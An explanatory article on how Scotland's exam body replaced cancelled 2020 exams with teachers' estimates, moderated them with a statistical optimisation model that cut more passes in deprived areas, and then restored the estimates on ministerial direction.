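# Scotland's 2020 exam grades: the SQA's statistical moderation and its reversal

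## The cancelled exams and the teachers' estimates

In spring 2020 the Scottish Government cancelled the year's school exams because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The Scottish Qualifications Authority (SQA), the public body that sets and awards Scotland's school qualifications, asked teachers to estimate the grade each pupil would have achieved. It then changed about a quarter of the estimates, mostly downwards, using a statistical model built on each school's past results. The changes lowered grades more for pupils in deprived areas than for others. A week after results day the Education Secretary, John Swinney, ordered the SQA to restore every lowered grade to the teacher's estimate.

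### The SQA and its courses

The SQA is a statutory corporation, responsible under the Education (Scotland) Act 1996 for devising qualifications and deciding who is entitled to them. Jean Blair, its chief operations officer, described its position to the UK COVID-19 Inquiry in *Witness Statement of Jean Blair* (2025). The SQA is separate from the government but reports to Scottish ministers, who appoint its board and can issue directions that it must obey. In 2020 ministers decided whether exams went ahead, and the board decided what replaced them, subject to any direction from ministers.

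Schools and colleges, which the SQA calls centres, enter candidates for graded courses at three levels of rising difficulty: National 5, Higher and Advanced Higher. Pupils take them mostly in the last three years of secondary school. The grades run from A to D, with "No Award" below, and the pass rate is the share of entries graded A to C. In 2019 it was 78.2% at National 5, 74.8% at Higher and 79.4% at Advanced Higher. The SQA sets no quota of grades, but the national pass rates change slowly. The Higher rate fell by only 2.4 percentage points between 2016 and 2019.

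Teachers had always supplied estimates, placing almost every candidate each spring on a nine-band scale with two bands each for grades A, B and C. After the exams, SQA staff and senior subject specialists met to set the grade boundaries (the marks needed for each grade), which they lowered or raised if a paper had proved harder or easier than intended. The estimates gave them a rough idea of how able the year's candidates were. An estimate could also support a pupil's case when illness or another exceptional circumstance had disrupted an exam. Otherwise, estimates had no direct effect on a pupil's grade.

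### From cancellation to estimates

On 17 March 2020 a contingency group of government, SQA and education bodies agreed to keep preparing for the exams. The next day the First Minister announced that schools would close, and Swinney (2020) wrote to Fiona Robertson, the SQA's chief executive, commissioning an "alternative certification model". Swinney told Parliament on 19 March that the exams, held every spring since 1888, would not take place. The SQA (2020) later told a parliamentary committee that 138,000 young people had been due to sit them.

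The SQA worked from three principles: fairness to all learners; safe and secure certification within public health advice; and the integrity and credibility of the qualifications system, with standards maintained over time. It later gave the third as its reason for changing teachers' estimates. According to Blair, Swinney's commission required the SQA to maintain standards, but Swinney's letter contains no such requirement. It asks that pupils' hard work be "rightly and fairly recognised". Swinney may have given the instruction in conversation, since the letter follows up a discussion that afternoon. Priestley, Shapira and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Review of National Qualifications Experience 2020*, the independent review that the government commissioned after the reversal, treat all three principles as the government's. They heard little criticism of the principles themselves, though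 some interviewees thought the SQA had let standards over time override fairness to learners.

In its *Update on school closures and exams* of 19 March, the Scottish Government promised a model that combined teachers' estimates with coursework and prior attainment, meaning a candidate's results at the level below. Coursework would have given the SQA something that each candidate had produced. On 22 March new health advice stopped pupils from completing it in school, and Royal Mail advised that it could not safely collect it all, so the SQA dropped Higher and Advanced Higher coursework on 24 March. It already held some National 5 work, but on 2 April its board decided that markers could not handle it safely and that counting it would be unfair to pupils who had not finished theirs. Directors of education and parents' groups thought the SQA had given up too soon. Priestley and colleagues accepted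 the decision as pragmatic.

With coursework gone, the only other evidence about individual candidates was their prior attainment, which was incomplete. Nearly all Advanced Higher candidates had a Higher in the same subject, but more than a fifth of Higher candidates had no matching National 5, and the SQA had no usable prior attainment data for National 5 candidates. England could use national tests taken at the end of primary school, but Scotland's standardised assessments were diagnostic, and schools gave them at different points in the year.

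### What centres submitted

The SQA therefore asked teachers to provide far more detail than usual by 29 May. *Information for Centres Producing Estimates* (2020), issued on 20 April, set out three steps. Teachers chose a grade and band in the ordinary way, placed the candidate on a finer scale of 19 refined bands, and then ranked everyone within each refined band. If 15 National 5 mathematics candidates were in refined band 6, for instance, teachers had to rank them from 1 to 15, and the SQA discouraged ties. The refined bands were narrow, with the lowest C covering notional marks of 50 to 51% and the one above it covering 52 to 54%.

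Teachers could use preliminary exams ("prelims", the schools' own mock papers), class tests, practical work and any coursework they could reach as evidence. The SQA told them to judge performance across the whole course, to set no new tests, and to treat work done after schools closed with caution. An estimate could include "inferred" attainment, so teachers could allow for improvement they expected before the exam. Some teachers could not reach the evidence because it was in a locked school or already with the SQA. The guidance did not rule out copying the prelim grade, and Priestley and colleagues found that some schools seemed to have done so. Teachers' unions and subject associations complained that the bands and rankings were complex and stressful. Teachers in large departments had to rank pupils they had never taught, and those in small departments might have no colleague to check their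 work.

Centres were mostly responsible for checking estimates before submission. The SQA recommended that two teachers and then the head sign off each course, and said the head "could consider" how the estimates compared with the previous three years' results. Councils, which run most of Scotland's schools, varied widely in how much scrutiny they added. Some compared estimates with past results and queried high ones, and at least one changed grades before they went to the SQA. Others did little more than pass on the SQA's guidance. Size did not explain the difference, since some of the most thorough systems were in small councils. In one council with extensive support, schools could still overrule the advice they received. Nearly 100 centres were outside council control.

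### The record of past estimates

In April the SQA compared earlier estimates with results, and found that in 2019 only 45% of candidates had received the grade their teacher estimated. It used this figure to argue that estimates would need moderation, an adjustment to keep standards consistent between centres and years. The SQA's *Methodology Report* (2020) gives the match as 48% at National 5, 44% at Higher and 43% at Advanced Higher, and 45% is the unweighted average of the three. Across all entries, the SQA's *Relationships between teacher estimates and results in Scotland* (2022) puts the 2019 figure at 47%. These figures count matches of whole grades. On the nine-band scale, about two-thirds of candidates finished within one band of their estimate. Grades B and C are only two bands wide, so a small misjudgement was often enough to change the grade.

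AlphaPlus, an assessment consultancy that the SQA hired to examine its options, took a more favourable view. Its report of 30 April found little evidence that Scottish teachers had systematically overestimated grades in earlier years. This is consistent with the 2019 figures, in which about 31% of entries received a higher grade than estimated and 23% a lower one. If the SQA had awarded the estimated grades that year, the pass rate would have been 78.6% instead of 78.2% at National 5, and 77.0% instead of 74.8% at Higher. There would have been fewer A grades. The estimates were clearly generous only at Advanced Higher, where they would have produced a pass rate of 84.0% instead of 79.4%.

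The two findings are compatible because teachers misjudged individuals in both directions, and most of the errors cancelled out across the country. The 45% is therefore a weaker argument for moderation than it appears. Adjusting a school's whole set of grades can correct for teachers being too generous overall, but it cannot identify which pupils they misjudged.

SPICe Spotlight's *National Qualifications* (2020), a briefing by the Scottish Parliament's researchers, pointed out that a teacher can judge work across the whole curriculum, while an exam samples part of it on one day. Exams are more consistent, and a marker who does not know the pupil cannot be swayed by sex, race or class. Some council officials told Priestley and colleagues that high estimates in 2020 gave a truer picture of what pupils could do. That may be true for some pupils, but it does not show that a B from one school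 meant the same as a B from another.

### Five ways of awarding grades

The SQA considered five ways of turning this information into grades. The simplest was to award the teachers' estimates unchanged. This would have favoured pupils with lenient teachers over those with strict ones, and the SQA rejected it as unfair to candidates and inconsistent with national standards.

The SQA tested multiple linear regression, a technique that predicts one quantity from several others, as a way to rely less on teachers' estimates. It built a model from estimates, coursework marks and prior attainment, all of which its awarding meetings already used, and tried it on 2019 data for English, mathematics, chemistry, physical education and history at National 5 and Higher. In every case, at least 40% of the predicted grades were wrong. More than half of teachers' own estimates had also been wrong, so the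 model was not obviously worse. But the trial had used coursework marks, which count towards the final grade and would not exist in 2020. The model also could not detect a centre that was lenient or harsh in all its estimates.

Under national moderation, the SQA would set a target for each grade in a course, such as 30% of entries at grade A, and assign whole bands of estimates to each grade, from the top down, until it met or passed its target. All candidates in a band would get the same grade, and national results would stay close to those of earlier years. When the SQA tested this on 2019 data, the usual nine bands proved too coarse, leaving the pass rate 11.3 percentage points too high in Higher chemistry and 7.5 points too high in mathematics. The 19 refined bands could ease that problem but would not address AlphaPlus's objection that a uniform national change would penalise centres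 that had estimated accurately.

Centre-level moderation addressed that objection by adding a second stage, in which the SQA would compare each centre's grades with that centre's past results. The comparison was difficult because many groups were small. In 2019, 73% of the combinations of centre and course had 25 or fewer candidates, and at least half of Advanced Higher groups had four or fewer. One strong pupil can greatly change the results of a group of four. Some centres were offering a course for the first time and had no past results to compare. If the comparison flagged a centre as unusual, the SQA would still have to decide what to do about it.

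The last option used the rank order. The SQA would give each centre a set of grades for a course and assign them from the top-ranked candidate down. Research suggested that teachers rank their pupils well, and AlphaPlus favoured using the rankings for fine adjustments. But a ranking doesn't measure attainment, so the best of 100 candidates at one centre might be heading for a C. The SQA would still have to decide how many of each grade a centre deserved, the same problem it had met with centre-level moderation.

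The SQA adopted none of the five as they stood. The method it eventually used included both a comparison with each centre's past results and a national check on each course. SPICe Spotlight noted in July that the SQA had not publicly consulted on its approach, whereas Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, had. According to the SQA's *Minutes of the meeting of the Board of Management* (2020), it had taken comments from about 50 teachers and other interested parties, but these were on the guidance for producing estimates.

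### The 2020 estimates

SQA received estimates for 511,070 entries from 467 centres on 29 May, according to its *2020 National Qualifications and Awards Results Report* (2020). The estimates were far higher than the previous year's results.

| Level | Grade A: 2019 results | Grade A: 2020 estimates | Pass rate: 2019 results | Pass rate: 2020 estimates | Rise in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
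| National 5 | 35.1% | 41.6% | 78.2% | 88.6% | 10.4 |
| Higher | 28.3% | 39.3% | 74.8% | 88.8% | 14.0 |
| Advanced Higher | 31.8% | 45.2% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 13.4 |

Teachers also estimated far more A grades than they had the year before. In 2019 they estimated an A for 23.8% of Higher entries, fewer than the exams went on to award. In 2020 they estimated an A for 39.3%. AlphaPlus had interpreted the earlier estimates correctly, but they came from years when estimates had almost no effect on final grades.

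The reasons for the change are uncertain. The SQA drew no firm conclusion, but thought that some teachers had been optimistic in the circumstances or had believed, rightly or wrongly, that this year group was stronger. In early May it had also sent centres their past estimates and results, so some may have noticed that they usually predicted too few As and corrected for it. The directors of education suggested to Priestley and colleagues that teachers had judged how each pupil would do if exam day went well. That is reasonable for an individual pupil, but every year some pupils have a bad day, so estimates made this way will be too high nationally. The reviewers found no sign that schools had been pressured to inflate grades.

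The SQA told centres on 20 April that it would moderate their estimates, although Blair dates the firm decision later. Officials told the reviewers that, until the figures came in, they had hoped to make few adjustments. Priestley and colleagues thought the research on predicted grades meant the gap should have surprised nobody. Scotland's own record made the officials' hope more reasonable than this suggests, at least for the national totals. After seeing the estimates, the SQA concluded that it could not accept them and still maintain standards over time. Its staff replaced the names of candidates and centres with codes on 3 June and began moderating three days later.

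## How the statistical model changed grades

The moderation that began in June compared teachers' estimates with two sets of limits, one for the whole country and one for each centre. When estimates fell outside the limits, a computer program changed grades until they fitted within them. The SQA published the details in its methodology report on 4 August 2020, the day pupils received their results. The secondary teachers' union SSTA (2020) said it had asked about the method at two informal meetings and learned nothing.

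### National and centre limits

For each of the 129 courses, the SQA drew up a starting point distribution, the national spread of grades it expected in 2020. It relied mainly on the 2019 results for Higher and Advanced Higher, and averaged the 2018 and 2019 results for National 5. Subject specialists reviewed the figures and sometimes adjusted them, for instance to allow for a recent trend. Priestley and colleagues found no other step in the methodology report that involved qualitative judgement, though the SQA told them that subject staff had also reviewed the model's results.

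The SQA put a 90% confidence interval around each expected figure, reflecting how much results in that course usually varied. Popular courses had narrow ranges. Tes' *SQA results day 2020* (2020), a report on the SQA's media briefing, gives the expected pass rate as 85.3% to 87.4% in National 5 English but 67% to 89.6% in National 5 Gaelic (Learners), which few pupils take. According to SQA's *2020 National Qualifications and Awards Results* (2020), the estimated pass rate was above the range in 99 of the 129 courses.

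Each centre also had a tolerance range for every grade in every course. To set the range for A grades in Higher history, for example, the SQA ranked all centres by the share of their history entries that had earned an A, separately for each year from 2016 to 2019. It split each year's ranking into 20 groups and averaged each group's share over the four years, which gave a scale of 20 percentages from the weakest results to the strongest. The SQA then found where a centre's worst and best years fell on the scale, and allowed two more groups in each direction. A centre that had ranged between groups 8 and 11 could therefore have any share of As between the percentages for groups 6 and 13. Centres whose results had varied more from year to year got wider ranges.

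Centres with only one or two years of results in a course had too little history for this. The SQA widened their past range to five groups before adding the usual two on each side, so they had nine of the 20 groups to move within. If a centre had no past results in a course, the SQA accepted its estimates unchanged. This applied to 6,549 entries (1.3% of the total). Priestley and colleagues report that classes of five or fewer were also exempt from the comparison with past results. The SQA's results-day report mentions only the exemption for centres with no history.

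The SQA ran the process "blind", in Blair's word, without information on a candidate's gender, centre or council, and considered this essential to fairness. The model also did not use pupils' own earlier results, so a Higher pupil's National 5 grade could affect the outcome only through the teacher's estimate.

### Moving as few candidates as possible

The SQA then had to choose which grades to change so that every centre and every course ended up within its limits. It used mixed integer linear programming, a technique for making a quantity as small as possible while satisfying a set of constraints. Here the quantity was the number of candidates moved to a different grade. The constraints were each centre's limits for every grade and for the pass rate, together with the national limits for the course. "Integer" refers to unknowns that must be whole numbers, such as the number of candidates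 moved.

The SQA also penalised large moves more heavily. If *n*₁, *n*₂ and *n*₃ are the numbers of candidates moved by one, two and three grades, the program minimised something like *n*₁ + *w*₂*n*₂ + *w*₃*n*₃. The higher the penalties *w*₂ and *w*₃, the more small moves the program makes to avoid a large one.

Teachers had spent much of May ranking their pupils, and the SQA told journalists that it treated the rank order as "sacrosanct". No pupil could overtake a classmate whom the teacher had ranked higher. But according to Blair, the SQA did not use the rankings to decide results, because they made the processing much slower without making the results better or more plausible. Instead, it moved whole refined bands, giving everyone in a band the same grade. Moving the bands in order preserved the ranking.

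### A worked example

An invented class of 20 shows the effect. The teacher estimates 8 As, 6 Bs, 4 Cs and 2 Ds, and the school's past results set upper limits of 5 As, 6 Bs and 5 Cs. For simplicity, the refined bands divide wherever necessary, and there are no lower limits, pass-rate limit or national check.

| Grade | Estimates | Upper limit | Moved in from above | Moved out below | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
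| A | 8 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| D | 2 | none | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The class has three too many As, so the lowest three become Bs. That makes nine Bs, and the lowest three of the original six become Cs. The class then has seven Cs, and the lowest two become Ds. Eight pupils drop a grade and two of them lose a pass, although the teacher's estimates for B and C were within the limits.

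Without the rule on rank order, the program could have met the same limits by moving only three pupils, one from A to C and two from A to D. With no penalties for large moves, it would have produced this solution, since it involved moving three pupils rather than eight. The rule prevented this because the three would have fallen below classmates whom the teacher thought weaker, so fairness between classmates required moving more pupils.

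Across Scotland, the SQA changed 133,762 estimates, lowering 124,564 and raising 9,198. More than a third of the lowered entries, 45,454, fell from a pass to a D or No Award. Almost all of these had been estimated Cs, and the SQA's figures imply that nearly four in ten of all C estimates became fails. Pass rates were still higher than in 2019, at 81.1% for National 5, 78.9% for Higher and 84.9% for Advanced Higher. At some schools, the SQA lowered a far larger share of estimates than the national average of 24%. Seith's *Revealed*, which used data released under freedom of information law, reported that the SQA had lowered just over half of the estimates at St Paul's High School in Glasgow and at Ardrossan Academy in North Ayrshire.

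### Criticisms of the method

Priestley and colleagues had neither the program's code nor the data on candidates. They considered analysing the data, but the government warned them that the SQA was unlikely to release it in time for a rapid review. They worked from the methodology report, interviews, and figures that schools and councils gave them. Priestley and colleagues criticised rules that the SQA had documented, but their explanations of how those rules produced particular results are largely hypotheses.

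Displacement, the chain of moves in the example, was one of those documented rules. When a refined band moved down into another grade, it pushed out the band already there instead of merging with it. The reviewers objected that pupils could be downgraded because their teacher had been generous to stronger classmates. That is unfair if the teacher overestimated only the A pupils, but moving everyone down is the right correction if the teacher was generous to everyone. The SQA had no evidence to show which had happened.

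The reviewers proposed moving only the lowest-ranked A pupils into grade B, and lowering B pupils only if B then exceeded its limit. This would not have helped the class in the example, where grade B was already at its limit. If the limit for B had been nine, only three pupils would have needed to drop a grade, and nobody would have lost a pass.

In figures from councils, the reviewers saw what they called an "avalanche", in which the fewest pupils dropped from A to B, more from B to C and the most from C to D. The national totals partly fit this pattern, as moderation left roughly 29,000 fewer As and nearly 44,000 fewer passes than teachers had estimated. But at National 5 and Higher, the estimates had exceeded the 2019 results by more for passes than for As. Any method that brought the totals back towards earlier years would therefore have changed more grades at the pass line, so the avalanche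 alone is not evidence against displacement.

Heads and councils also told the reviewers that some centres' results had ended up lower than in any of the previous four years. The tolerance range allowed this because it extended two groups below a centre's worst year. The SQA had extended it downwards to avoid raising grades unnecessarily where teachers expected a weak year. But a program that moves as few candidates as possible would not push a centre well below its upper limit unless something else required it.

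Priestley and colleagues suspected that the national limits caused extra downgrades. If a course still had too many passes after every centre had met its own limits, the program had to lower more grades somewhere, perhaps at centres whose estimates were already acceptable. Higher courses with poor results in 2019 would have been especially likely to be affected, because the SQA based their expected grades mainly on that year. Moving whole bands could also have lowered more grades than necessary. If five of the eight A pupils in the example had shared the lowest A band, moving that band down would have left three As when the limit allowed five.

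The reviewers thought the SQA should have stopped moderation from taking any centre below its past average, which would have protected these centres. But raising the lower limit would also have increased more grades at centres where teachers expected a weak year, and some teachers already objected strongly when the SQA raised their estimates without good reason.

Small classes were a problem well beyond the rarest subjects. In 2019 at least half of all National 5 classes had 19 or fewer candidates, and at least half of Higher classes had 14 or fewer. Results in such small groups vary widely from year to year, but the SQA said sample size was not critical to its method because the range covered a centre's best and worst years with extra room on both sides. The reviewers doubted that the extra room was enough, noting that teachers of small classes know this year's six pupils may be very different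 from last year's. Teachers had shown the reviewers cases of heavy moderation in small courses, but without the full data the reviewers could not say how common these were.

Priestley and colleagues also criticised the SQA for penalising large grade changes instead of forbidding them. According to the SQA, 96.1% of the changes were by a single grade. The remaining 5,254, about 1% of all entries, were larger. They would have made a ban on extreme changes one of the program's constraints, and had the program minimise the difference from past results. This would have prevented drops of three grades, but it might have left the program with no solution for centres whose estimates were far above their past results, unless the SQA relaxed those centres' limits.

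On results day, Guy Nason, a statistician at Imperial College London, published *SQA Exams* (2020), a commentary on the methodology report. He disputed the SQA's claim that the optimisation made the process objective, because somebody had to choose the penalties, and different penalties might have changed different pupils' grades. The SQA had also run the program with slightly different constraints and kept those whose results best suited its principles. Nason asked whether this meant "we tried different fudge factors to get the outcome we want". Trying several settings is normal when building a model, but the SQA had not published enough for outsiders to judge its choices. Nason called for the SQA to publish the full algorithm and anonymised sample data.

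Nason also found it inconsistent to treat teachers' grades as fallible but their rankings as fixed. According to Blair's later account, the order of pupils within a refined band had no effect, so this objection applies only to the order of the bands. Some bands were only two or three marks wide, so a teacher could easily put two similar pupils in neighbouring bands the wrong way round. If a new grade boundary fell between those bands, the wrong pupil was downgraded.

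Nason's broader complaint was that these were supposed to be national qualifications. A driving test result doesn't depend on how other people in the same town have driven, but under the model's design, a pupil's grade in 2020 could depend on the estimates for classmates and on earlier pupils' results. The exemption for centres new to a course added another inequality. Since 93% of the SQA's changes were downward, pupils at those centres probably benefited from keeping their estimates. The SQA defended the exemption by saying it had no fair basis for changing them.

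Priestley and colleagues raised a more basic objection in their review, which the Scottish Government published. They argued that the procedure could not be fair to individuals because it used no information about them. It did use the teacher's estimate for each pupil, but it could check that estimate only against other people's results. Better limits or penalties would not have changed this.

### The dropped plan for talks

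The SQA had considered talking to schools, which might have supplied some of the missing information. In a paper for its Qualifications Committee dated 6 May, it planned to explore whether there was time to discuss changes in estimated attainment with schools, colleges or councils. It abandoned the idea in early June after seeing how high the estimates were. An SQA official told the reviewers that "the sledge hammer was because of the estimates".

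The directors of education, who oversee schools for Scotland's 32 councils, had asked for such talks in April. They accepted that the SQA could not deal with every centre, so they offered to have each council examine a first draft of the grades and discuss departments or schools whose results were out of line with earlier years. Some councils had already sent the SQA their schools' reasons for unusual estimates, and others had collected the reasons and were waiting to be asked. One director said it had taken an hour and forty minutes to analyse a council's results after they came out.

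Robertson, the SQA's chief executive, told the contingency group on 30 June that talks with centres would be neither practical nor fair. Blair says the SQA decided against them because it would have had to talk to 500 centres about 60 subjects before August. The SQA thought that, to be fair, it would have to offer to discuss every candidate, and it saw no fair way to select only some. Centres would also have supplied different amounts and kinds of evidence, which the SQA did not know how to weigh consistently.

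The scale of the task was a good reason not to hold talks with every centre, but the directors had not asked for that. Talks with councils, which they had offered, could also have treated centres unequally. Nearly 100 centres had no council to speak for them, and a well-organised council might have won back grades that an equally deserving school elsewhere would have lost. Priestley and colleagues nonetheless concluded that talks with councils had been possible. In October the SQA told its board that their review had not explained how to hold such talks fairly.

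The reviewers also thought that the SQA could have searched the draft results for anomalies in June, with help from government and council statisticians. A search could have found courses with implausible results while there was still time to adjust the limits for everyone, though it would not have determined what grade any pupil deserved. The SQA instead relied on appeals to correct individual grades after pupils had received them.

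## Who lost grades, and the return to teachers' estimates

By results day, 4 August 2020, the SQA had lowered 124,564 teacher estimates. In *Deputy First Minister*, a statement to Parliament a week later, Swinney (2020) put the number of candidates with at least one lowered grade at just under 76,000. They made up more than half of the year's 138,000 candidates and had an average of 1.6 grades lowered each.

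### The effect by deprivation

SQA's equality impact assessment, *2020 Alternative Certification Model* (2020), gives pass rates by deprivation. It sorts candidates into fifths by home postcode, using the Scottish Index of Multiple Deprivation (SIMD), which ranks small areas of the country. Each cut in the table is the estimated pass rate minus the awarded pass rate, in percentage points.

| SIMD fifth | Higher: 2019 | Higher: 2020 estimates | Higher: 2020 awards | Cut at Higher | Cut at National 5 | Cut at Advanced Higher |
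|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most deprived | 65.3% | 85.1% | 69.9% | 15.2 | 10.5 | 10.8 |
| Second | 68.3% | 86.3% | 73.8% | 12.5 | 9.1 | 8.8 |
| Third | 73.4% | 88.2% | 77.3% | 10.9 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Fourth | 76.9% | 89.6% | 80.6% | 9.0 | 6.9 | 7.7 |
| Least deprived | 81.7% | 91.5% | 84.6% | 6.9 | 5.2 | 7.3 |

The widely reported Higher figures, about 15 points for the most deprived fifth and 7 for the least, are therefore correct. At all three levels, the more deprived the area, the larger the cut. The most and least deprived fifths each lost roughly 3,800 Higher passes, although the least deprived fifth had more than twice as many entries.

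These figures cover only passes, so they don't show drops from an A to a B. The SQA did not publish A grades by level of deprivation in the assessment.

The model did not use postcodes. The pattern came from the gap between teachers' estimates and their schools' past results, which was much wider in deprived areas. At Higher, the estimated pass rate was 19.8 percentage points above the 2019 result for the most deprived fifth and 9.8 points above it for the least deprived. The SQA removed 77% of this excess for the most deprived fifth and 70% for the least. If it had removed 70% from both, the most deprived fifth would still have lost about 14 points and the least deprived about 7. The wider gap therefore accounts for about seven of the eight points by which the two groups' losses differed. At National 5 and Advanced Higher, the SQA removed a smaller share of the excess from the most deprived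 fifth than from the least.

This calculation compares the 2020 pupils with a different year group, so it can't show that teachers in deprived areas were too generous. The 2019 figures are better evidence because the same pupils had both an estimate and an exam result. The Scottish Government's analysis of them for the SQA covered publicly funded mainstream schools. At Higher, teachers had overestimated the pass rate by about 7.5 percentage points in the most deprived fifth and underestimated it by about 2 points in the least deprived. The difference of nearly ten points is about the same as in 2020. Much of the larger cut in deprived areas probably offset a tendency to overestimate that existed before estimates decided grades.

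But the same figures also support the SQA's critics. Nearly all of the 2019 overestimation in the most deprived fifth was at grade C. Teachers there estimated an A for 15.6% of Higher entries, and 16.4% earned one, so they had not been generous to their strongest pupils. Both the SQA and Priestley and colleagues cite research by the economist Gill Wyness on predicted grades for university applicants, which found that teachers often underestimate high-achieving disadvantaged students. Correcting for average generosity could therefore penalise the pupils teachers were least likely to have overestimated.

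### Two views of fairness

The government compared the awards with the 2019 results, and Swinney told Parliament that by that measure pass rates had risen more for young people from deprived backgrounds than for any other group. At National 5, the pass rate rose by 5.3 points in the most deprived fifth and 1.3 points in the least deprived. At Advanced Higher, the rises were 10.9 and 3.5 points. At Higher, they were 4.6 and 2.9 points, but the second most deprived fifth had the largest rise, at 5.5 points. The 2019 results were also a weak basis for comparison. Against the average for 2016 to 2019, the Higher pass rate for the most deprived fifth rose by only 2.3 points.

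Critics compared the awards with teachers' estimates and worried mainly about able pupils in schools with weak past results. Bruce Adamson, the Children and Young People's Commissioner Scotland, headed the independent office that defends children's rights. He said in the *Commissioner's Statement* (2020) that the statistical approach "privileged the appearance of fairness over actual fairness".

Both comparisons can be accurate. Suppose a school has never had more than two As in a class of 20, and the model allows it three. In 2020, five pupils would have earned an A in the exam, and the teacher estimates all five correctly. The SQA lowers two of those estimates to a B. The school still has more As than ever, so its results have improved, but two pupils have lost a grade they would have earned. Equally good pupils at a school with a stronger record would have kept their As.

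The SQA's own check for unfairness could not have identified these two pupils, because it counted only passes. The SQA compared the gap in pass rates between more and less deprived areas with the existing gap from 2016 to 2019, and treated a wider gap as a sign of disadvantage. At Higher, the gap between the most and least deprived fifths fell from 16.4 percentage points in 2019 to 14.7 after moderation, so the results passed the check. The teachers' estimates would have narrowed the gap to 6.4 points.

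Priestley and colleagues thought praise for the narrower gap relied on the wrong measure, because that measure hid what had happened to high-attaining pupils from poorer backgrounds and to improving schools. They had seen examples from schools but not the national data, and called for more research into how common such cases were. The SQA told them that using socio-economic status in the model would have made it subjective and introduced bias. That is a reason not to adjust grades by postcode, but the SQA could still have checked how moderation affected strong pupils in weak schools.

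### Warnings before results day

Several people and organisations had raised concerns months earlier. The children's commissioner wrote to the SQA's chief executive in April and again in July. In June the commissioner's young advisers sent the SQA a rapid assessment of the model's effect on children's rights, and in July the commissioner's office published an independent assessment. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, offered the SQA support on 9 April. By May the regulator and the Scottish Parliament's education committee were concerned that the SQA had produced no equality impact assessment. Swinney said this was a matter for the SQA.

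The most specific warning came in a letter of 15 July from Johann Lamont, a Labour member of the Scottish Parliament, copied to Swinney. Lamont passed on constituents' fears that using schools' past results would "disproportionately punish schools in more deprived communities" and over-reward those in affluent ones. The constituents were largely right about the pattern of cuts but mostly wrong about over-rewarding, since the SQA raised few grades and the least deprived areas lost passes too.

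The SQA published its equality assessment on results day. It had discussed bias in teachers' estimates since March, trained teachers to recognise it, and consulted equality groups in June. Priestley and colleagues found that the SQA had paid less attention to whether moderation itself might be unfair, and they saw little sign of a comprehensive assessment until July, after the SQA had finalised the results. Emails between the SQA and the government suggested to them that ministers did not grasp the likely public reaction until seeing the results and the assessment at the end of July. According to Blair, the SQA answered that it was developing the model in real time, so the assessment had to develop with it.

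In May, the SQA reviewed the 2019 estimates by deprivation to find groups whom teachers had underestimated, and concluded that pupils in deprived areas were not among them. The same figures implied that any method bringing estimates back towards past results would remove more passes in deprived areas. The SQA could therefore have foreseen this pattern two months before results day, though nobody could have calculated the size of the final effect before moderation ended in July.

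The SQA could check very little for other groups, because it held candidates' sex and date of birth but not their race, disability or additional support needs. The Scottish Government held such data, but the two bodies were still working out how to share it when the results came out. The SQA's statement that it had identified no disadvantaged group therefore applied only to sex, age and deprivation.

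### The planned appeals

The SQA relied on free appeals, which it called the post-certification review, to correct individual grades. It planned to send each school a list of candidates whose awards were lower than their teachers' estimates. With a pupil's permission, the school could submit the evidence behind the estimate, such as prelim papers, assignments or practical work. A senior examiner in the subject would then decide whether the evidence supported a higher grade. Pupils who needed the result for a college or university place would have priority.

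The examiner could restore the estimated grade, leave the moderated grade unchanged, or award one in between. The examiner could also lower the grade further if the evidence was very weak. A school that thought the SQA had not followed its own procedure could take the case further, but the examiner's academic judgement was final.

Blair argues that if the SQA had been able to complete this review, it would have resolved "most if not all" concerns about wrong grades. Unlike the model, the review could draw on each pupil's own work. But it covered fewer cases than Blair suggests. It was limited to lowered grades, so it could not help a pupil whose teacher had estimated too low and whose estimate the SQA had accepted, unless the school concluded that it had reached the estimate unfairly. A successful review also depended on the school having enough evidence, and some pupils had much less than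 others when schools closed.

The SQA had considered opening reviews to everyone in any group that its equality analysis found to be disadvantaged. It rejected the idea partly because teachers' estimates had been generous, so reviews might have lowered as many grades as they raised. This casts some doubt on the SQA's confidence that the review would satisfy pupils whose grades had been lowered, though it does not mean that most of them would have lost their appeals.

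The main objection to the appeals process was that schools had to do the work. Priestley and colleagues expected tens of thousands of appeals, and head teachers told them that the SQA was shifting its burden onto schools. Staff would have had to assemble the evidence in August, as pupils returned to classrooms for the first time since March. Pupils would have had to wait, which could have harmed their mental health and lost them a university place. They also could not appeal for themselves, because only a school or college could submit a request.

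The directors of education thought the SQA should have made clearer that the grades issued on 4 August were not final. The SQA had included a fourth stage in its model since April, but it called this stage "appeals", a process that affects few pupils in an ordinary year. Clearer communication might have reduced the shock of results day, but a pupil downgraded because of their school's record would still have had to wait for the school to prove that the teacher's estimate was right.

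### The week of protest

Ministers at first defended the results. According to a government email of 6 August, Swinney wanted officials to do "lots of digging in the stats" to show that moderation had not disadvantaged young people from deprived backgrounds. Ministers were also concerned, Swinney later told Parliament, that accepting teachers' estimates would inflate grades and undermine the value of the qualifications.

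On Friday 7 August young people demonstrated in George Square in Glasgow. The children's commissioner wrote to Swinney and the SQA the same day, calling for an apology and a remedy. The commissioner's office also helped a campaign group, SQA: Where's Our Say, hold an online meeting on 10 August where young people could describe what had happened to them. Swinney spoke to several pupils who had written in. The SQA meanwhile kept preparing for appeals.

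By 10 August the government had changed its position. The First Minister, Nicola Sturgeon, admitted that it "did not get it right" and promised a solution that would work for individuals without requiring them to appeal. In an analysis for BBC (2020), political reporter Philip Sim pointed out that this left little alternative to teachers' grades, because any other method of judging individuals would have given teachers more work while they were reopening schools. Sim also noted a political advantage, since the difficulty of matching an exceptionally high pass rate would arise only after the next Scottish election, due in 2021.

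### The direction of 11 August

Swinney apologised to Parliament on 11 August and withdrew every lowered grade. He used a power in the Education (Scotland) Act 1996 to direct the SQA to replace each one with the teacher's estimate, with effect from 10 pm that day. Pupils whose grades the SQA had raised kept them, because some had already secured university or college places with those results. The government also promised enough extra places that nobody would lose one to a pupil whose grades had gone up.

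Swinney gave three reasons for the reversal. He said the risk of grade inflation was real but mattered less than the risk that young people, particularly from working-class backgrounds, would conclude that the system was against them however hard they worked. The pandemic had also harmed this year group so much that more generous grades might help to compensate. Finally, 2020 was unique, so the decision need not set a precedent.

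None of these reasons depended on the estimates being accurate. Swinney did not criticise the SQA. He told Parliament that it had done what it was asked to do, which was to make the 2020 qualifications comparable with those of any other year. This supports Blair's account that the commission required the SQA to maintain standards.

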